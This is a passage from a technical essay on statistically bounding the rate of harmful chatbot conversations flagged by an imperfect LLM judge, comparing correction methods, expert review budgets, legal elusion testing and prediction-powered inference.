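The ceiling is (11.52 − 4.48) ÷ (0.700 − 0.0004), or about 10.1 per 10,000, compared with 6.7 when only the false-positive rate was uncertain. The shares do not have to be equal. Giving 0.5% to the flag rate, 2.5% to the false-positive rate and 2% to the sensitivity lowers the ceiling to 9.8. The developer has to choose the split before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards to get the lowest ceiling would raise the real error above 5%.

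The same rule applies to a choice among judges. For the toxicity data, Chen and colleagues calculated lower limits on the sensitivity and specificity of all three models and gave each of the six limits one sixth of the 5%. Dividing GPT-4's flag rate of 56.2% by its sensitivity limit of 75.5% gave a ceiling of 74.4%. The ceilings from the other two models were 78.5% and 90.6%. All six limits hold together with at least 95% probability, so it is valid to take the lowest ceiling. Without splitting the 5% this way, the lowest ceiling would tend to come from whichever judge's sensitivity had been overestimated by chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation is still slightly optimistic, because it ignores sampling error in the flag rates and uses the same responses to measure flag rates and accuracy.

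Splitting the allowed error is safe but gives looser bounds than necessary, because it plans for all three estimates being badly wrong at once. DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, found that two-sided intervals built this way were about 45% longer than standard ones in an antibody survey. They describe a less conservative method, which uses a small part of the allowed error to set a range for the test's error rates, then uses the rest to test each possible prevalence against the least favourable error rates in that range. Toulis instead tests every combination of prevalence and error rates, keeps those the data don't rule out, and takes the highest remaining prevalence as the upper bound.

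Bayer and colleagues use a method called melding, which draws random values for the three quantities from distributions that match the exact limits, computes the corrected rate for each draw, and takes a high percentile of the results as the upper bound. The three values are rarely all extreme in the same draw, so this bound is lower than the one from splitting. In the example, the 95th percentile is about 6.9 per 10,000, compared with 10.1 from splitting. The evidence that melding achieves its stated error rate comes from simulations rather than a proof, so how far the lower bound can be trusted depends on how closely those simulations resemble a harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

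None of these methods fully makes up for not knowing the judge's exact error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this uncertainty in a pass-or-fail test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen threshold. It finds that practical tests do much worse than one that uses the judge's true error rates.

### When the prior sets the limit

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution for what the developer believes about each unknown before seeing the data. If the prior is right, the resulting 95% upper limit has a 95% probability of exceeding the harm rate. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, point out that the number of positive tests alone can't determine the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, so the analysis needs real prior information about the test.

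With a million conversations, the flag rate is known almost exactly. If the sensitivity is 80%, each possible false-positive rate corresponds to one harm rate, so a belief about the false-positive rate implies a belief about the harm rate. The flags add little beyond ruling out false-positive rates much higher than 10.8 per 10,000. The table uses the same 1,080 flags and treats all harm rates as equally likely beforehand.

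| Prior belief about the false-positive rate | 95% upper limit on harm rate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 12.8 |
| About 10 per 10,000, as firm as if experts had found 10 false flags in 10,000 conversations | 7.3 |
| About 10 per 10,000, as firm as if experts had found 1,000 false flags in 1,000,000 conversations | 2.0 |

The limit falls by a factor of more than six, although nobody has reviewed any conversations. The lower limits are justified if experts did the reviews, but if the developer merely feels confident about the judge, the limit of 2.0 reflects only that confidence. If the true false-positive rate were 9 per 10,000 instead of 10, the harm rate would be about 2.3, which is above that limit.

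The upper limit can depend heavily on the prior. In Gelman and Carpenter's analysis of an antibody survey where 1.5% of people tested positive, the upper end of the 95% interval was 16% under a weak prior on how much the test's accuracy varied between studies, and 2.1% under a stronger one. Most of that difference came from sensitivity, which only three studies had measured. They argue that other methods depend on similar assumptions but often hide them, for example by treating the test's accuracy as the same everywhere. That is a fair defence of stating a prior openly, and it also means that a developer should publish the limit under several priors, including one that allows nearly perfect specificity. If only the strongest prior gives an acceptable limit, the safety claim depends on the evidence for that prior.

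A flat prior can't replace evidence about missed harm either. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) combine flat priors with a small human-labelled sample to restrict a judge's error rates to 75% intervals. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a small random sample would probably contain no harmful outputs, so the sensitivity interval would be the middle 75% of the prior, from 12.5% to 87.5%. Shen and colleagues note that intervals that are too narrow introduce bias, but they accept some bias to keep the average error of their estimates small. A 75% interval is too narrow for an upper bound, and a sensitivity range that comes entirely from the prior gives the developer no information about the judge.

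### The bounds compared

The table shows the results of applying each method to the same million conversations, with a true harm rate of 1.0 per 10,000. In the middle column of figures, the observed flag counts and the 80% sensitivity are treated as exact. In the last column, they are treated as samples too, and the 5% is split equally among the uncertain quantities. The unflagged sample contains 30,000 conversations and no harm.

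| Upper bound | What must hold | Flag counts and sensitivity exact, per 10,000 | All inputs uncertain, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags alone | Nothing about the judge's accuracy | No bound | No bound |
| Flag rate ÷ sensitivity | The known-harm set represents real harms | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| Corrected rate with the lower limit on false positives | As above, and the reviewed harmless outputs represent ordinary traffic | 6.7 | 10.1 |
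| Flag rate + limit on missed harm | The unflagged sample is random and experts recognise harm | 11.8 | 12.7 |
| Checked flags + limit on missed harm | As above, with experts also reading all 1,080 flags | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Checked flags ÷ sensitivity | Experts judge the flags correctly and the known-harm set represents real harms | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Bayesian limit | The prior on the false-positive rate is right | 2.0 to 12.8, depending on the prior | Depends on the priors for both error rates |

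## How many flagged and unflagged outputs experts must review

The bounds in the last table differ as much in the expert time they require as in size. At one minute per conversation, experts could read all 1,080 flagged conversations in 18 hours, but measuring the judge's specificity well enough to correct the flag rate would take about 20 years of full-time work. A developer can spend expert time on four kinds of evidence: the judge's specificity, the flags themselves, a sample of unflagged conversations, and a known-harm set.

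### Measuring specificity

Suppose the developer wants to know the false-positive rate to within 0.4 per 10,000. If experts review n harmless conversations, the usual 95% margin of error on a false-positive rate f is 1.96 × √(f × (1 − f) ÷ n). Setting this margin to 0.00004, with f at 0.001, gives

n = 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.00004² ≈ 2,400,000

That is more than twice the traffic in the example, and the estimate is still imprecise. Dividing the margin by s − f, which is about 0.8, gives a margin of 0.5 per 10,000 on the harm rate. The developer would report a harm rate of 1.0 per 10,000, plus or minus 0.5, and that margin would hold only if the sensitivity were exactly 80%. Halving the margin would take four times as many reviews.

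The experts could estimate the harm rate more precisely without the judge. A random sample of 2.4 million conversations would contain about 240 harmful ones, and counting them would give the rate to within 0.13 per 10,000.

In a specificity test, experts spend nearly all their time reading conversations that the judge passed, which can't be false positives. If they read only the 1,080 flagged conversations, they find the 1,000 false flags. Dividing 1,000 by the roughly 999,900 harmless conversations gives the false-positive rate for this traffic almost exactly, because a few missed harms barely change a denominator that large. But the experts have then also counted the true flags, so the developer no longer needs to correct for false positives.

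### Reading the flags

If the experts read all 1,080 flags, they find all 80 true ones, so the rate of flagged harm in these million conversations is 0.8 per 10,000, with no sampling error. As an estimate for future traffic, this rate does have sampling error, and its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.96 per 10,000.

Reviewing a random 200 of the flagged conversations would take a little over three hours and find about 15 harmful ones. The upper limit on precision would then be 11.3%. Multiplying this by the flag rate of 0.108% gives an upper limit on flagged harm of about 1.2 per 10,000. So reviewing the other 880 would lower the limit by 0.4 per 10,000.

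Reviewing only flagged conversations cannot put an upper limit on missed harm, however many are reviewed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* for any filter that passes some items to reviewers and leaves out the rest. Suppose two versions of the traffic have identical flagged conversations, but the unflagged ones are all harmless in the first version and all harmful in the second. Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations would see the same evidence in both, so they would have to report the same limit. For that limit to be valid in the second version, it must allow for every unflagged conversation being harmful.

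That extreme is absurd for a chatbot, but a tiny rate of missed harms can still mean many missed harms when the pool is huge. The logs that Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues used to calibrate their counting system included 1.37 million records that scored below the cut-off for a match. Only 0.42% of them were matches, but that is almost 5,800 records. In the running example, one unflagged conversation in 50,000 is harmful, and those conversations make up a fifth of all the harm.

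### Sampling the unflagged conversations

Cutting the clean sample of unflagged conversations from 30,000 to 3,000 raises the ceiling on missed harm tenfold. The totals below include the 0.8 per 10,000 from the flags:

| Unflagged conversations reviewed, no harm found | Ceiling on missed harm, per 10,000 | Ceiling on all harm, per 10,000 | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 94% |
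| 30,000 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 55% |

The last column uses the true missed-harm rate, 20 in 998,920. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 conversations would nearly always contain no harms. But it would also contain none most of the time if the judge missed ten times as much harm, because the expected number of harms in the sample would be only 0.6, the same as in 30,000 conversations at the true rate.

A cleverer way of choosing conversations can't reduce the work by much unless the developer assumes something about where the missed harm is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate a minimum for any audit that is valid whatever the unflagged pool contains. They let the audit read every flag for free and choose each conversation in the light of what it has already found. Suppose that such an audit has to show that the judge missed fewer than 100 harms, may be wrong 5% of the time, and has to succeed at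 least 95% of the time when there are no missed harms. When there are none, it needs on average at least

(0.95 − 0.05) × 998,920 ÷ 100 ≈ 9,000

unflagged reviews. A plain random sample needs about 29,500, so the most that ingenuity could save is a factor of a little over three.

In the example, a sample of 30,000 has a 33% chance of containing exactly one harm and a 12% chance of containing more. With one harm, the ceiling on missed harm rises from 1.0 to 1.6 per 10,000, and the ceiling on total harm rises to 2.4. With two, the ceilings are 2.1 and 2.9. The developer should report whichever ceiling matches the count. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, reviewers read 300 of 70,000 excluded sentences and want to show that the filter missed no more than 1,000 relevant sentences, or 1% of a corpus of 100,000. If they find no relevant sentences, the limit is 853 missed sentences,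 which meets the target. Finding one raises the limit to 1,287, which is above the target.

A developer who draws a second sample after an unlucky first one and reports the better result cannot claim 95% confidence in the bound. If the missed-harm rate were really 1.0 per 10,000, a clean sample of 30,000 would occur 5% of the time with one attempt but almost 10% of the time with two. The developer can change the judge in response to the harm that turned up, but those reviews then count as development data, and the new judge needs a fresh sample.

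A better way to prepare for bad luck is to plan for a few finds from the start:

| Harms the plan tolerates | Unflagged reviews for a ceiling of 1.0 per 10,000 | Chance of meeting it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |

Lawyers plan checks of discarded documents in the same way. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, calculates the sample size from the largest acceptable share of relevant documents in the discarded pile. In its example, a sample of 1,078 with no more than 7 relevant documents shows with 95% confidence that the share is below 1.33%. The article recommends an approximation called the Wilson interval, with the exact Clopper–Pearson limit as an alternative. The exact limit is safer for rare harms, because when a sample contains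 none, the one-sided Wilson limit is about 2.7/n, which is slightly too low compared with the exact 3/n.

### Using a known-harm set

The judge caught 80 of 100 known harms, so the one-sided 95% lower limit on its sensitivity is 72%. If it also caught at least 72% of the harmful conversations in the traffic, the 80 confirmed flags imply at most 80 ÷ 0.72 = 111 harmful conversations in total, or about 1.1 per 10,000.

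This calculation leaves out chance variation in how many harms the judge catches. A judge that catches 72% of harms on average could easily catch only 80 out of 120. If the developer allows a 2.5% chance of error for the sensitivity and another 2.5% for the number of catches, the limit for these million conversations rises to about 1.3 per 10,000. The 1.4 in the last section's table also allows for month-to-month variation in the number of harmful conversations.

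Testing the judge on 100 known harms takes much less work than reviewing unflagged conversations, and it shows that the judge's sensitivity is at least 72%. If experts read 30,000 unflagged conversations and find no harms, they can conclude only that sensitivity is at least 45%, because up to 98 missed harms remain possible in addition to the 80 confirmed flags.

For this, the developer must assume that the judge catches known and unknown harms at the same rate. The easiest way to violate that assumption is to fill the known-harm set with harms that the judge itself found. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that relevant items found only among those a filter selected aren't a fair sample of all relevant items. Suppose that 50 of the 100 known harms came from the judge's earlier flags and that it flags all 50 again. If it catches 40 of the other 50, it scores 90 out of 100, and the lower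 limit on sensitivity becomes 84%. The implied ceiling on the harm rate, before allowing for chance in how many harms the judge catches, is then 0.96 per 10,000, which is below the true rate.

A representative set of harms is very hard to get, because reading outputs at random turns up so few. In practice the set has to come from user complaints, incident reports or deliberate attempts to provoke bad replies, all of which over-represent harms that somebody noticed or thought of. For example, a user who is pleased to have a delusion confirmed is unlikely to complain.

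An unflagged sample gives some protection against a bad set. If the judge caught only 40% of harmful conversations, the 80 true flags would come from a total of 200, and the ceiling of 1.3 per 10,000 would be much too low. A sample of 30,000 unflagged conversations would then contain 3.6 harms on average, with a 97% chance of at least one. A sample of 3,000 would have a 30% chance. The smaller sample takes only 50 hours to review and seems worth doing, but finding no harms in it would provide little reassurance.

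These are the costs for the million conversations, at one minute per review:

| Evidence | Expert reviews | Time | Harm rate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, to correct the flag rate | 2,400,000 | 20 years | 1.0 ± 0.5, if sensitivity is exactly 80% |
| All flags | 1,080 | 18 hours | 0.8 from flagged conversations, no limit on the rest |
| All flags and 3,000 unflagged | 4,080 | 68 hours | at most 10.8 if the sample is clean |
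| All flags and 30,000 unflagged | 31,080 | 518 hours | at most 1.8 if the sample is clean |
| All flags and 100 known harms | 1,080, plus the work of collecting the set | 18 hours, plus collection | at most 1.3 |

### Dividing the reviews between the two groups

With less time than it takes to read everything they would like to, the experts have to divide it between flagged and unflagged conversations. Let F be the number of flagged conversations they review, U the number of unflagged ones, p the flag rate, q the precision and m the missed-harm rate. If both samples are random, the variance of the estimated harm rate is

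p² × q × (1 − q) ÷ F + (1 − p)² × m × (1 − m) ÷ U

For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when one more review would reduce it equally in either group. If it would help more in one, moving a review there would lower the total. Setting the two reductions equal gives

U ÷ F = (1 − p) × √(m × (1 − m)) ÷ (p × √(q × (1 − q)))

Under this rule, which statisticians call Neyman allocation, experts in the example review about 16 unflagged conversations for each flagged one (0.00447 ÷ 0.000283). The unflagged group is 925 times as large, but nearly all its conversations are harmless, so experts learn little from each one.

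With 5,000 reviews, the rule assigns about 300 to flagged conversations and 4,700 to unflagged ones, and the standard error is 0.67 per 10,000. A simple random sample of 5,000 from all traffic would have a standard error of 1.41 per 10,000, and the experts would have to read about 22,000 random conversations to reduce it to 0.67. Above about 18,000 reviews, the rule would call for more flagged conversations than exist, so the experts read all of them and use the remaining reviews on unflagged conversations.

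The formula needs the precision and the missed-harm rate, which the review is meant to estimate. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models, and instead allocate reviews in proportion to each group's size. Proportional allocation would be a poor choice here because only about 5 of 5,000 reviews would go to flagged outputs, and the variance would be only 6% lower than for a simple random sample.

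A rough guess at the number of harms the judge misses is good enough for choosing the ratio. Suppose the judge misses 80 harms in the million instead of 20, which makes the best ratio 32 to 1. A developer who used 16 to 1 would get a variance only about 1.5% above the minimum.

The general plan dates from 1970, when the statistician Tenenbein described it as double sampling. A cheap classifier labels every unit, and an expensive, accurate one labels a subsample of the whole. Tenenbein worked out how many units each should label to get the smallest variance for a given cost, or the lowest cost for a given variance. His version works well for a common category, but a random subsample of this traffic contains about one flag per thousand conversations, so the gain is again about 6%. The judge becomes useful when the experts sample its flags separately and at a much higher rate.

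Splitting reviews equally between flagged and unflagged outputs can work when the target is common. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) did this to check a rule that had kept 1,870 records for a literature review and excluded 840. A rater who couldn't see the rule's decisions judged 120 records from each group. The rule had discarded an estimated 77 eligible records, or 6.2% of all eligible records in the pool, which corresponds to about 11 of the 120 excluded records in the sample. By contrast, a sample of 120 unflagged conversations would almost certainly contain no harm, so the ceiling on the missed-harm rate would be about 2.5%, or 250 times the true harm rate.

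An upper bound may call for a different split of reviews than an estimate, because it shrinks differently as reviews are added. When experts find no harm in a sample of U unflagged conversations, the unflagged part of the bound is 3/U, so each further review lowers it by less. Suppose a developer has read 200 flags and has time for 880 more reviews. If the experts have read 3,000 unflagged conversations, another 880 without harm lower the bound on missed harm from 10.0 to 7.7 per 10,000. If they have already read 30,000, another 880 lower it only from 1.00 to 0.97. Reading the remaining 880 flags instead lowers the bound on flagged harm by about 0.4 per 10,000 in either case. So a developer with a small budget should put most of it into unflagged conversations, and one with a large budget should read every flag.

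With a small budget, the judge hardly helps lower the bound. Experts who read 5,000 conversations chosen at random from all traffic would find no harm 61% of the time, and could then claim an upper bound of 6.0 per 10,000. Dividing the 5,000 reviews between flagged and unflagged conversations gives a bound of about 7.4 per 10,000, but raises the chance of finding no harm in the unflagged sample to 91%. Most of the bound still comes from the conversations nobody has read. The judge can also be used to choose unflagged conversations by a risk score, though this has its own complications.

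### Discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers have faced this problem for years in American litigation, where each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions. Each side often uses software to rank the documents and sets aside the low-ranking ones. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a guide to one such program, calls the unread low-ranking documents the "discard pile" and the percentage of them that are relevant the "elusion rate". For a chatbot, the discard pile corresponds to the unflagged conversations and the elusion rate to the missed-harm rate.

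The customary sample is far too small for rare harms. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field developed an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399, because a sample of that size gives the elusion rate with 95% confidence and a margin of two percentage points. That margin is 200 times the harm rate in the example. Even if experts found no harm in 2,399 unflagged outputs, the upper bound on the rate of missed harm would be 12.5 per 10,000.

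A better model comes from a price-fixing case about chicken, in which a federal court in Illinois ordered a protocol for reviewing documents in January 2018. As ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost In re Broiler Chicken* describes it, the protocol combined 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that software had excluded. An expert on the case then read all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from.

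An expert who knows what the software decided may just agree with it. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) compares such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. It argues that nobody can bound the resulting error if reviewers know or can guess the earlier label. A developer can prevent this with almost no extra work by shuffling flagged and unflagged conversations into one queue. With 1,080 flagged and 30,000 unflagged conversations, about one in 29 is flagged, and the experts can't tell which.

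The 1,000 documents that people had already read are included because checking the discard pile alone can overestimate recall (the lawyers' term for sensitivity), as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns. If the software selects a relevant document and a tired reviewer marks it irrelevant, a sample of the discard pile won't reveal the mistake. In the chatbot case, the equivalent mistake is the first expert clearing a harmful conversation that the judge flagged.

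In another federal case, the parties disagreed about what a random sample had shown. According to the law firm Sidley, the plaintiff found 2 relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 discarded ones. The other side asked for a specific search of the same pile, which returned 28 documents, all of them relevant. The two results can both be right. If the pile had held 50,000 documents, the sample would imply about 42 relevant ones, and a good search might well find 28 of them. Similarly, a developer's targeted search of unflagged conversations can reveal kinds of harm that the judge misses, and it proves that there are at least as many harmful cases as it finds. But those cases can't be added to the random sample's count, and a search that finds nothing doesn't give an upper bound on the rate.

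### When the experts make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the experts are always right. If they instead wrongly called one harmless conversation in 1,000 harmful, which would be an excellent error rate for subtle cases, they would report about 30 harms in 30,000 unflagged conversations, when the expected number of real ones is 0.6. The ceiling on missed harm would then be about 13.6 per 10,000, when it could have been 1.0 without these errors. The bound would still be valid, since false alarms can only raise it, but the developer would have spent 500 hours to reach the same ceiling that the judge's flag rate and sensitivity give without anyone reading traffic.

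The same thing happens in databases. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) simulates workers who look for duplicates among 1,000 pairs of records, 100 of which are real duplicates. The workers catch 90% of the duplicates they see, and the method uses the number of duplicates reported by only one worker to estimate how many remain. When the workers raise no false alarms, they find about 83 duplicates and the method estimates that 16.6 remain, which is almost exactly right. When they wrongly mark 1% of clean pairs, it overestimates the total by more than 30%, even though one pair in ten is a real duplicate. If harm occurred in only one conversation in 10,000, the same error rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every real harm.

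Every conversation that an expert calls harmful therefore needs a second review. This would add only about 110 reviews to the 31,080 already needed, about 30 from the unflagged sample and 80 from the flagged conversations. If the second reviewers corrected nine out of ten mistakes, about 3 false harms would remain in the unflagged sample, and the ceiling would fall from 13.6 to roughly 2.6 per 10,000. It would fall to 1.0 only if they corrected every mistake.

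A second reviewer can easily correct a slip of attention, but two people may misjudge a borderline conversation in the same way. Dobi and colleagues report that when experts at Pinterest re-examine posts that a language model has wrongly marked as violations, most are borderline and few are plainly innocent. Reviewers of chatbot conversations will probably make more mistakes on the 1,000 false flags than on random traffic, since something in those conversations led the judge to flag them. The second reviewers need the written definition in front of them, and they shouldn't know the first verdict. The developer should therefore add some conversations that the first reviewers cleared, because a queue of only those that somebody has called harmful would reveal the verdict.

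Pinterest uses a version of this check for its daily figures. When the measured rate jumps, the company reruns the model on the same posts and sends an expert the violations that contributed most. It treats the jump as suspect until the expert has ruled on them.

A second review of the first reviewer's positives cannot recover harms that the first reviewer missed, and it can miss more, because both reviewers must now recognise a harm for it to count. If each independently recognises 90% of harms, only 81% are counted. Missing harms is the dangerous kind of reviewer error because it makes the bound too low. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the bound on harm missed by the judge stays valid if the developer divides it by a lower limit on the reviewers' sensitivity. If that limit is 81%, a sample of 30,000 in which reviewers find no harm gives a bound of about 1.2 per 10,000 instead of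 1.0. The harm count from the flagged outputs needs a similar correction. The result requires the limit to hold for every kind of harm, so an average of 81% is not enough if the reviewers nearly always miss one kind.

The developer can measure the reviewers' sensitivity by planting known harms in the queue. If it plants 59 and the review process confirms them all, the sensitivity to similar harms is at least 95%, though this limit has its own chance of error, which must be counted as part of the 5% allowed overall. The planted conversations also have to be as hard to recognise as the ones the reviewers are looking for.

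## What simulations show about correction methods at low harm rates

Several research teams have proposed methods that need only a few hundred expert labels. Experts label a small sample, the judge labels that sample and a much larger one, and a formula combines the results. The teams tested their formulas by simulation. They chose a true rate and a judge's accuracy, generated random labels to match, computed an interval, and repeated this thousands of times. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate, should be at least 95% for a 95% interval. The published coverage is good, but the lowest nonzero true rate simulated in the three main studies is 1%, a hundred times the rate in the running example.

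To see how the methods would perform at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, suppose experts label a random sample of 2,000 of the million conversations. On average, the sample contains 0.2 harmful conversations and two harmless ones that the judge flags.

### The corrected rate and its standard error

Lee and colleagues use the Rogan–Gladen correction, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from the expert labels. The width of the interval comes from the delta method, which treats the formula as a straight line near the estimates and adds up the variance that each one contributes. If the judge labels n conversations, and experts have identified m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful ones for checking it, then

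variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + r² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁] ÷ (s − f)²

The first term comes from sampling error in the flag rate, the second from error in the estimated specificity, and the third from error in the estimated sensitivity. When harm is rare, r² makes the third term tiny, while (1 − r)² barely reduces the second. With 2,000 harmless conversations and a separate set of 100 known harms, the three terms in the example are about 1.1, 499 and 0.02 billionths, so error in the estimated specificity accounts for more than 99% of the variance. The standard error is 8.9 per 10,000, so the 95% interval extends about 17 per 10,000 either side of the estimate of 1.0 per 10,000.

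Without the known-harm set, the method can't estimate sensitivity in most samples, because about 82% of random samples of 2,000 contain no harmful conversation and the estimate is then zero divided by zero. Lee and colleagues' interval adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of expert labels, which improves coverage in small samples. In a sample with no harmful conversation, this would set the sensitivity to 50% without any evidence. If the sample also contained two false flags, the interval would run from 0 to 19.5 per 10,000. With five or more false flags, which happens about one time in twenty, both ends would be negative, and cutting them off at zero would leave an interval from 0 to 0.

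Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of labels between harmful and harmless examples. In the example, their rule would label about 65 harmless conversations for each harmful one. This barely narrows the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty is about specificity, which is estimated from harmless conversations, and nearly all the labels already go to those.

Using the judge can make the estimate worse than using the experts' labels alone. If experts just counted the harmful conversations among their 2,000, the standard error would be 2.2 per 10,000, a quarter of the corrected rate's standard error. Lee and colleagues derived how accurate a judge must be to improve the estimate. In the example, the judge would have to flag fewer than about one in 21,000 harmless conversations, even if it could label unlimited traffic. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena,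 where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat a plain count of the human votes. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) concentrates on the denominator, s − f, known as Youden's J. When J is small, the correction greatly magnifies any difference between the judge's accuracy on the labelled set and on the traffic. But J is about 0.8 in the example, so the correction multiplies errors by only 1.25. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has almost the same J but produces a hundred times as many false flags as the example's judge. Choosing a judge by J, as some researchers recommend, could therefore be a serious mistake when harm is rare.

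### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It starts with the judge's average over the large sample, here the flag rate, and subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and the experts' labels in the small one:

estimate = flag rate − (false flags − missed harms) ÷ number of expert labels

In the example, each false flag among the 2,000 labelled conversations lowers the estimate by 5 per 10,000. The estimate is 10.8 per 10,000 with no false flags, 5.8 with one and 0.8 with two. About a third of samples have three or more, and the estimate is then usually negative.

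In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues give the variance when experts label m randomly chosen outputs:

variance = p(1 − p) ÷ n + [(1 − r) × f + r × (1 − s) − (p − r)²] ÷ m

With 2,000 labels, this gives a standard error of 7.1 per 10,000, so the interval extends about 14 per 10,000 on either side of the estimate, somewhat less than the 17 for the corrected rate. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the corrected rate unless the judge is perfect.

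Still, the plain expert count, with a nominal margin of 4.4 per 10,000, is much more precise than either. The bracketed term in the formula is roughly the share of conversations that the judge gets wrong. The method therefore improves on a plain count only when the judge's mistakes are rarer than the harm. That requires more than about half of the judge's flags to be right, but in the example 7.4% are right.

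A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = harmful share of expert labels + λ × (flag rate in the large sample − flag rate in the small one)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the variance is lowest at a weight of 0.074, which is almost exactly the judge's precision. It is then 6% lower than the variance of a plain count. Chen and colleagues show that no standard estimator can do better with large random samples and a yes-or-no judge. Two other methods achieve the same variance. One is maximum likelihood, which finds the harm rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all the labels most probable. The other replaces each flag with the estimated precision and each non-flag with the estimated missed-harm rate, then averages them.

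Lee and colleagues argue that prediction-powered inference fails when the labelled sample has a different harm rate from the traffic. They simulated traffic with a true harm rate of 50% and labelled samples with rates from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased.

The problem would be far worse for rare harm. Suppose a developer included 100 known harms among the 2,000 labelled conversations to measure the judge's sensitivity. The judge would miss about 20 of them, and the prediction-powered estimate would be about 101 per 10,000, a hundred times too high. The corrected rate would be unaffected, since it uses the harmful and harmless examples separately, but it requires the known harms to be representative of those in real traffic. Prediction-powered inference does not need this assumption if the labelled conversations are a random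 sample.

### Testing against a threshold

A developer may only need to show that the harm rate is below some threshold. Feng and colleagues start by assuming that the rate is at or above the threshold, and certify the model only if the data contradict this. Experts and the judge both label a small random sample, which gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. These estimates determine the flag rate to expect if the harm rate were exactly at the threshold. The test subtracts a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors from this expected flag rate, calculated from the same three sources of uncertainty as in the delta method. The model passes if the judge's flag rate on a large sample is below the reduced figure.

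In the example, with 2,000 cases labeled harmless and 100 known harms, the test would typically pass the model only for thresholds above about 16 per 10,000. Dividing the flag rate by the sensitivity gives a lower upper bound, 13.5 per 10,000, and requires no cases labeled harmless.

The test can wrongly certify a model when the labelled sample overstates the judge's false-positive rate, because the test then attributes too many flags to false alarms. Feng and colleagues show this with a small language model that misclassified 41% of the posts in a hate-speech dataset. In one sample of 25 labelled posts, the judge's false-positive rate appeared to be 53%. At that rate, the judge would be expected to flag 67% of posts if the model failed 30% of the time. It flagged only 44.7%, so the test certified the model as failing less than 30% of the time. In three other samples of 25, the same judge's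 false-positive rate appeared to be 0%, 8% and 16%. Feng and colleagues picked these samples to illustrate disagreements between tests, so the samples don't show how often such errors occur.

As one remedy, Feng and colleagues restrict the error rates to a range that the developer already believes contains the true values. Their widest "tight" range is within 5% of the true value. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that means knowing the rate to within 0.5 per 10,000, which would require experts to read about 1.5 million harmless conversations. They warn that the test may certify too many unsafe models if the assumed range is wrong.

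### What the simulations tested

The table compares the main simulations with the running example. For the running example, the labels are the 2,000 random ones.

| | Rates tried | Lowest nonzero rate, as a multiple of 1 in 10,000 | Expert labels | Expected harmful labels at that rate | Judge's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 0% to 100%, in steps of 5 points | 500 | 200 or 500 | 100 or 250, by design | 10% or 30% |
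| Chen and colleagues | 10% to 90%, in steps of 10 points | 1,000 | 20, 100 or 200 | 2, 10 or 20 | 20% to 40% |
| Feng and colleagues | 1% to 50% | 100 | 100 | 1 | 5% to 75% |
| Running example | 0.01% | 1 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The first two studies estimate rates of correct or preferred answers rather than harm, but the algebra is the same.

Lee and colleagues ran each setting 10,000 times, with 1,000 judge labels per run. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate in close to 95% of runs at every rate, while intervals around the uncorrected flag rate almost never did, except at a few values. But the simulations fixed the number of labelled positives in advance, so the method always had at least 100 examples for measuring sensitivity. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, finding 100 positives by random sampling would take about a million reviews.

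Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per setting, each with 2,000 outputs, and computed 90% intervals. All the corrected methods had roughly the right coverage, though the Rogan–Gladen intervals often contained the true rate more than 90% of the time when there were few labels. With the weakest judge, those intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals. They found the same pattern in real Chatbot Arena votes, using a random 10% as the labelled set, or about 40 to 50 votes per comparison. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and had close to 90% coverage. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true rate, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out very little.

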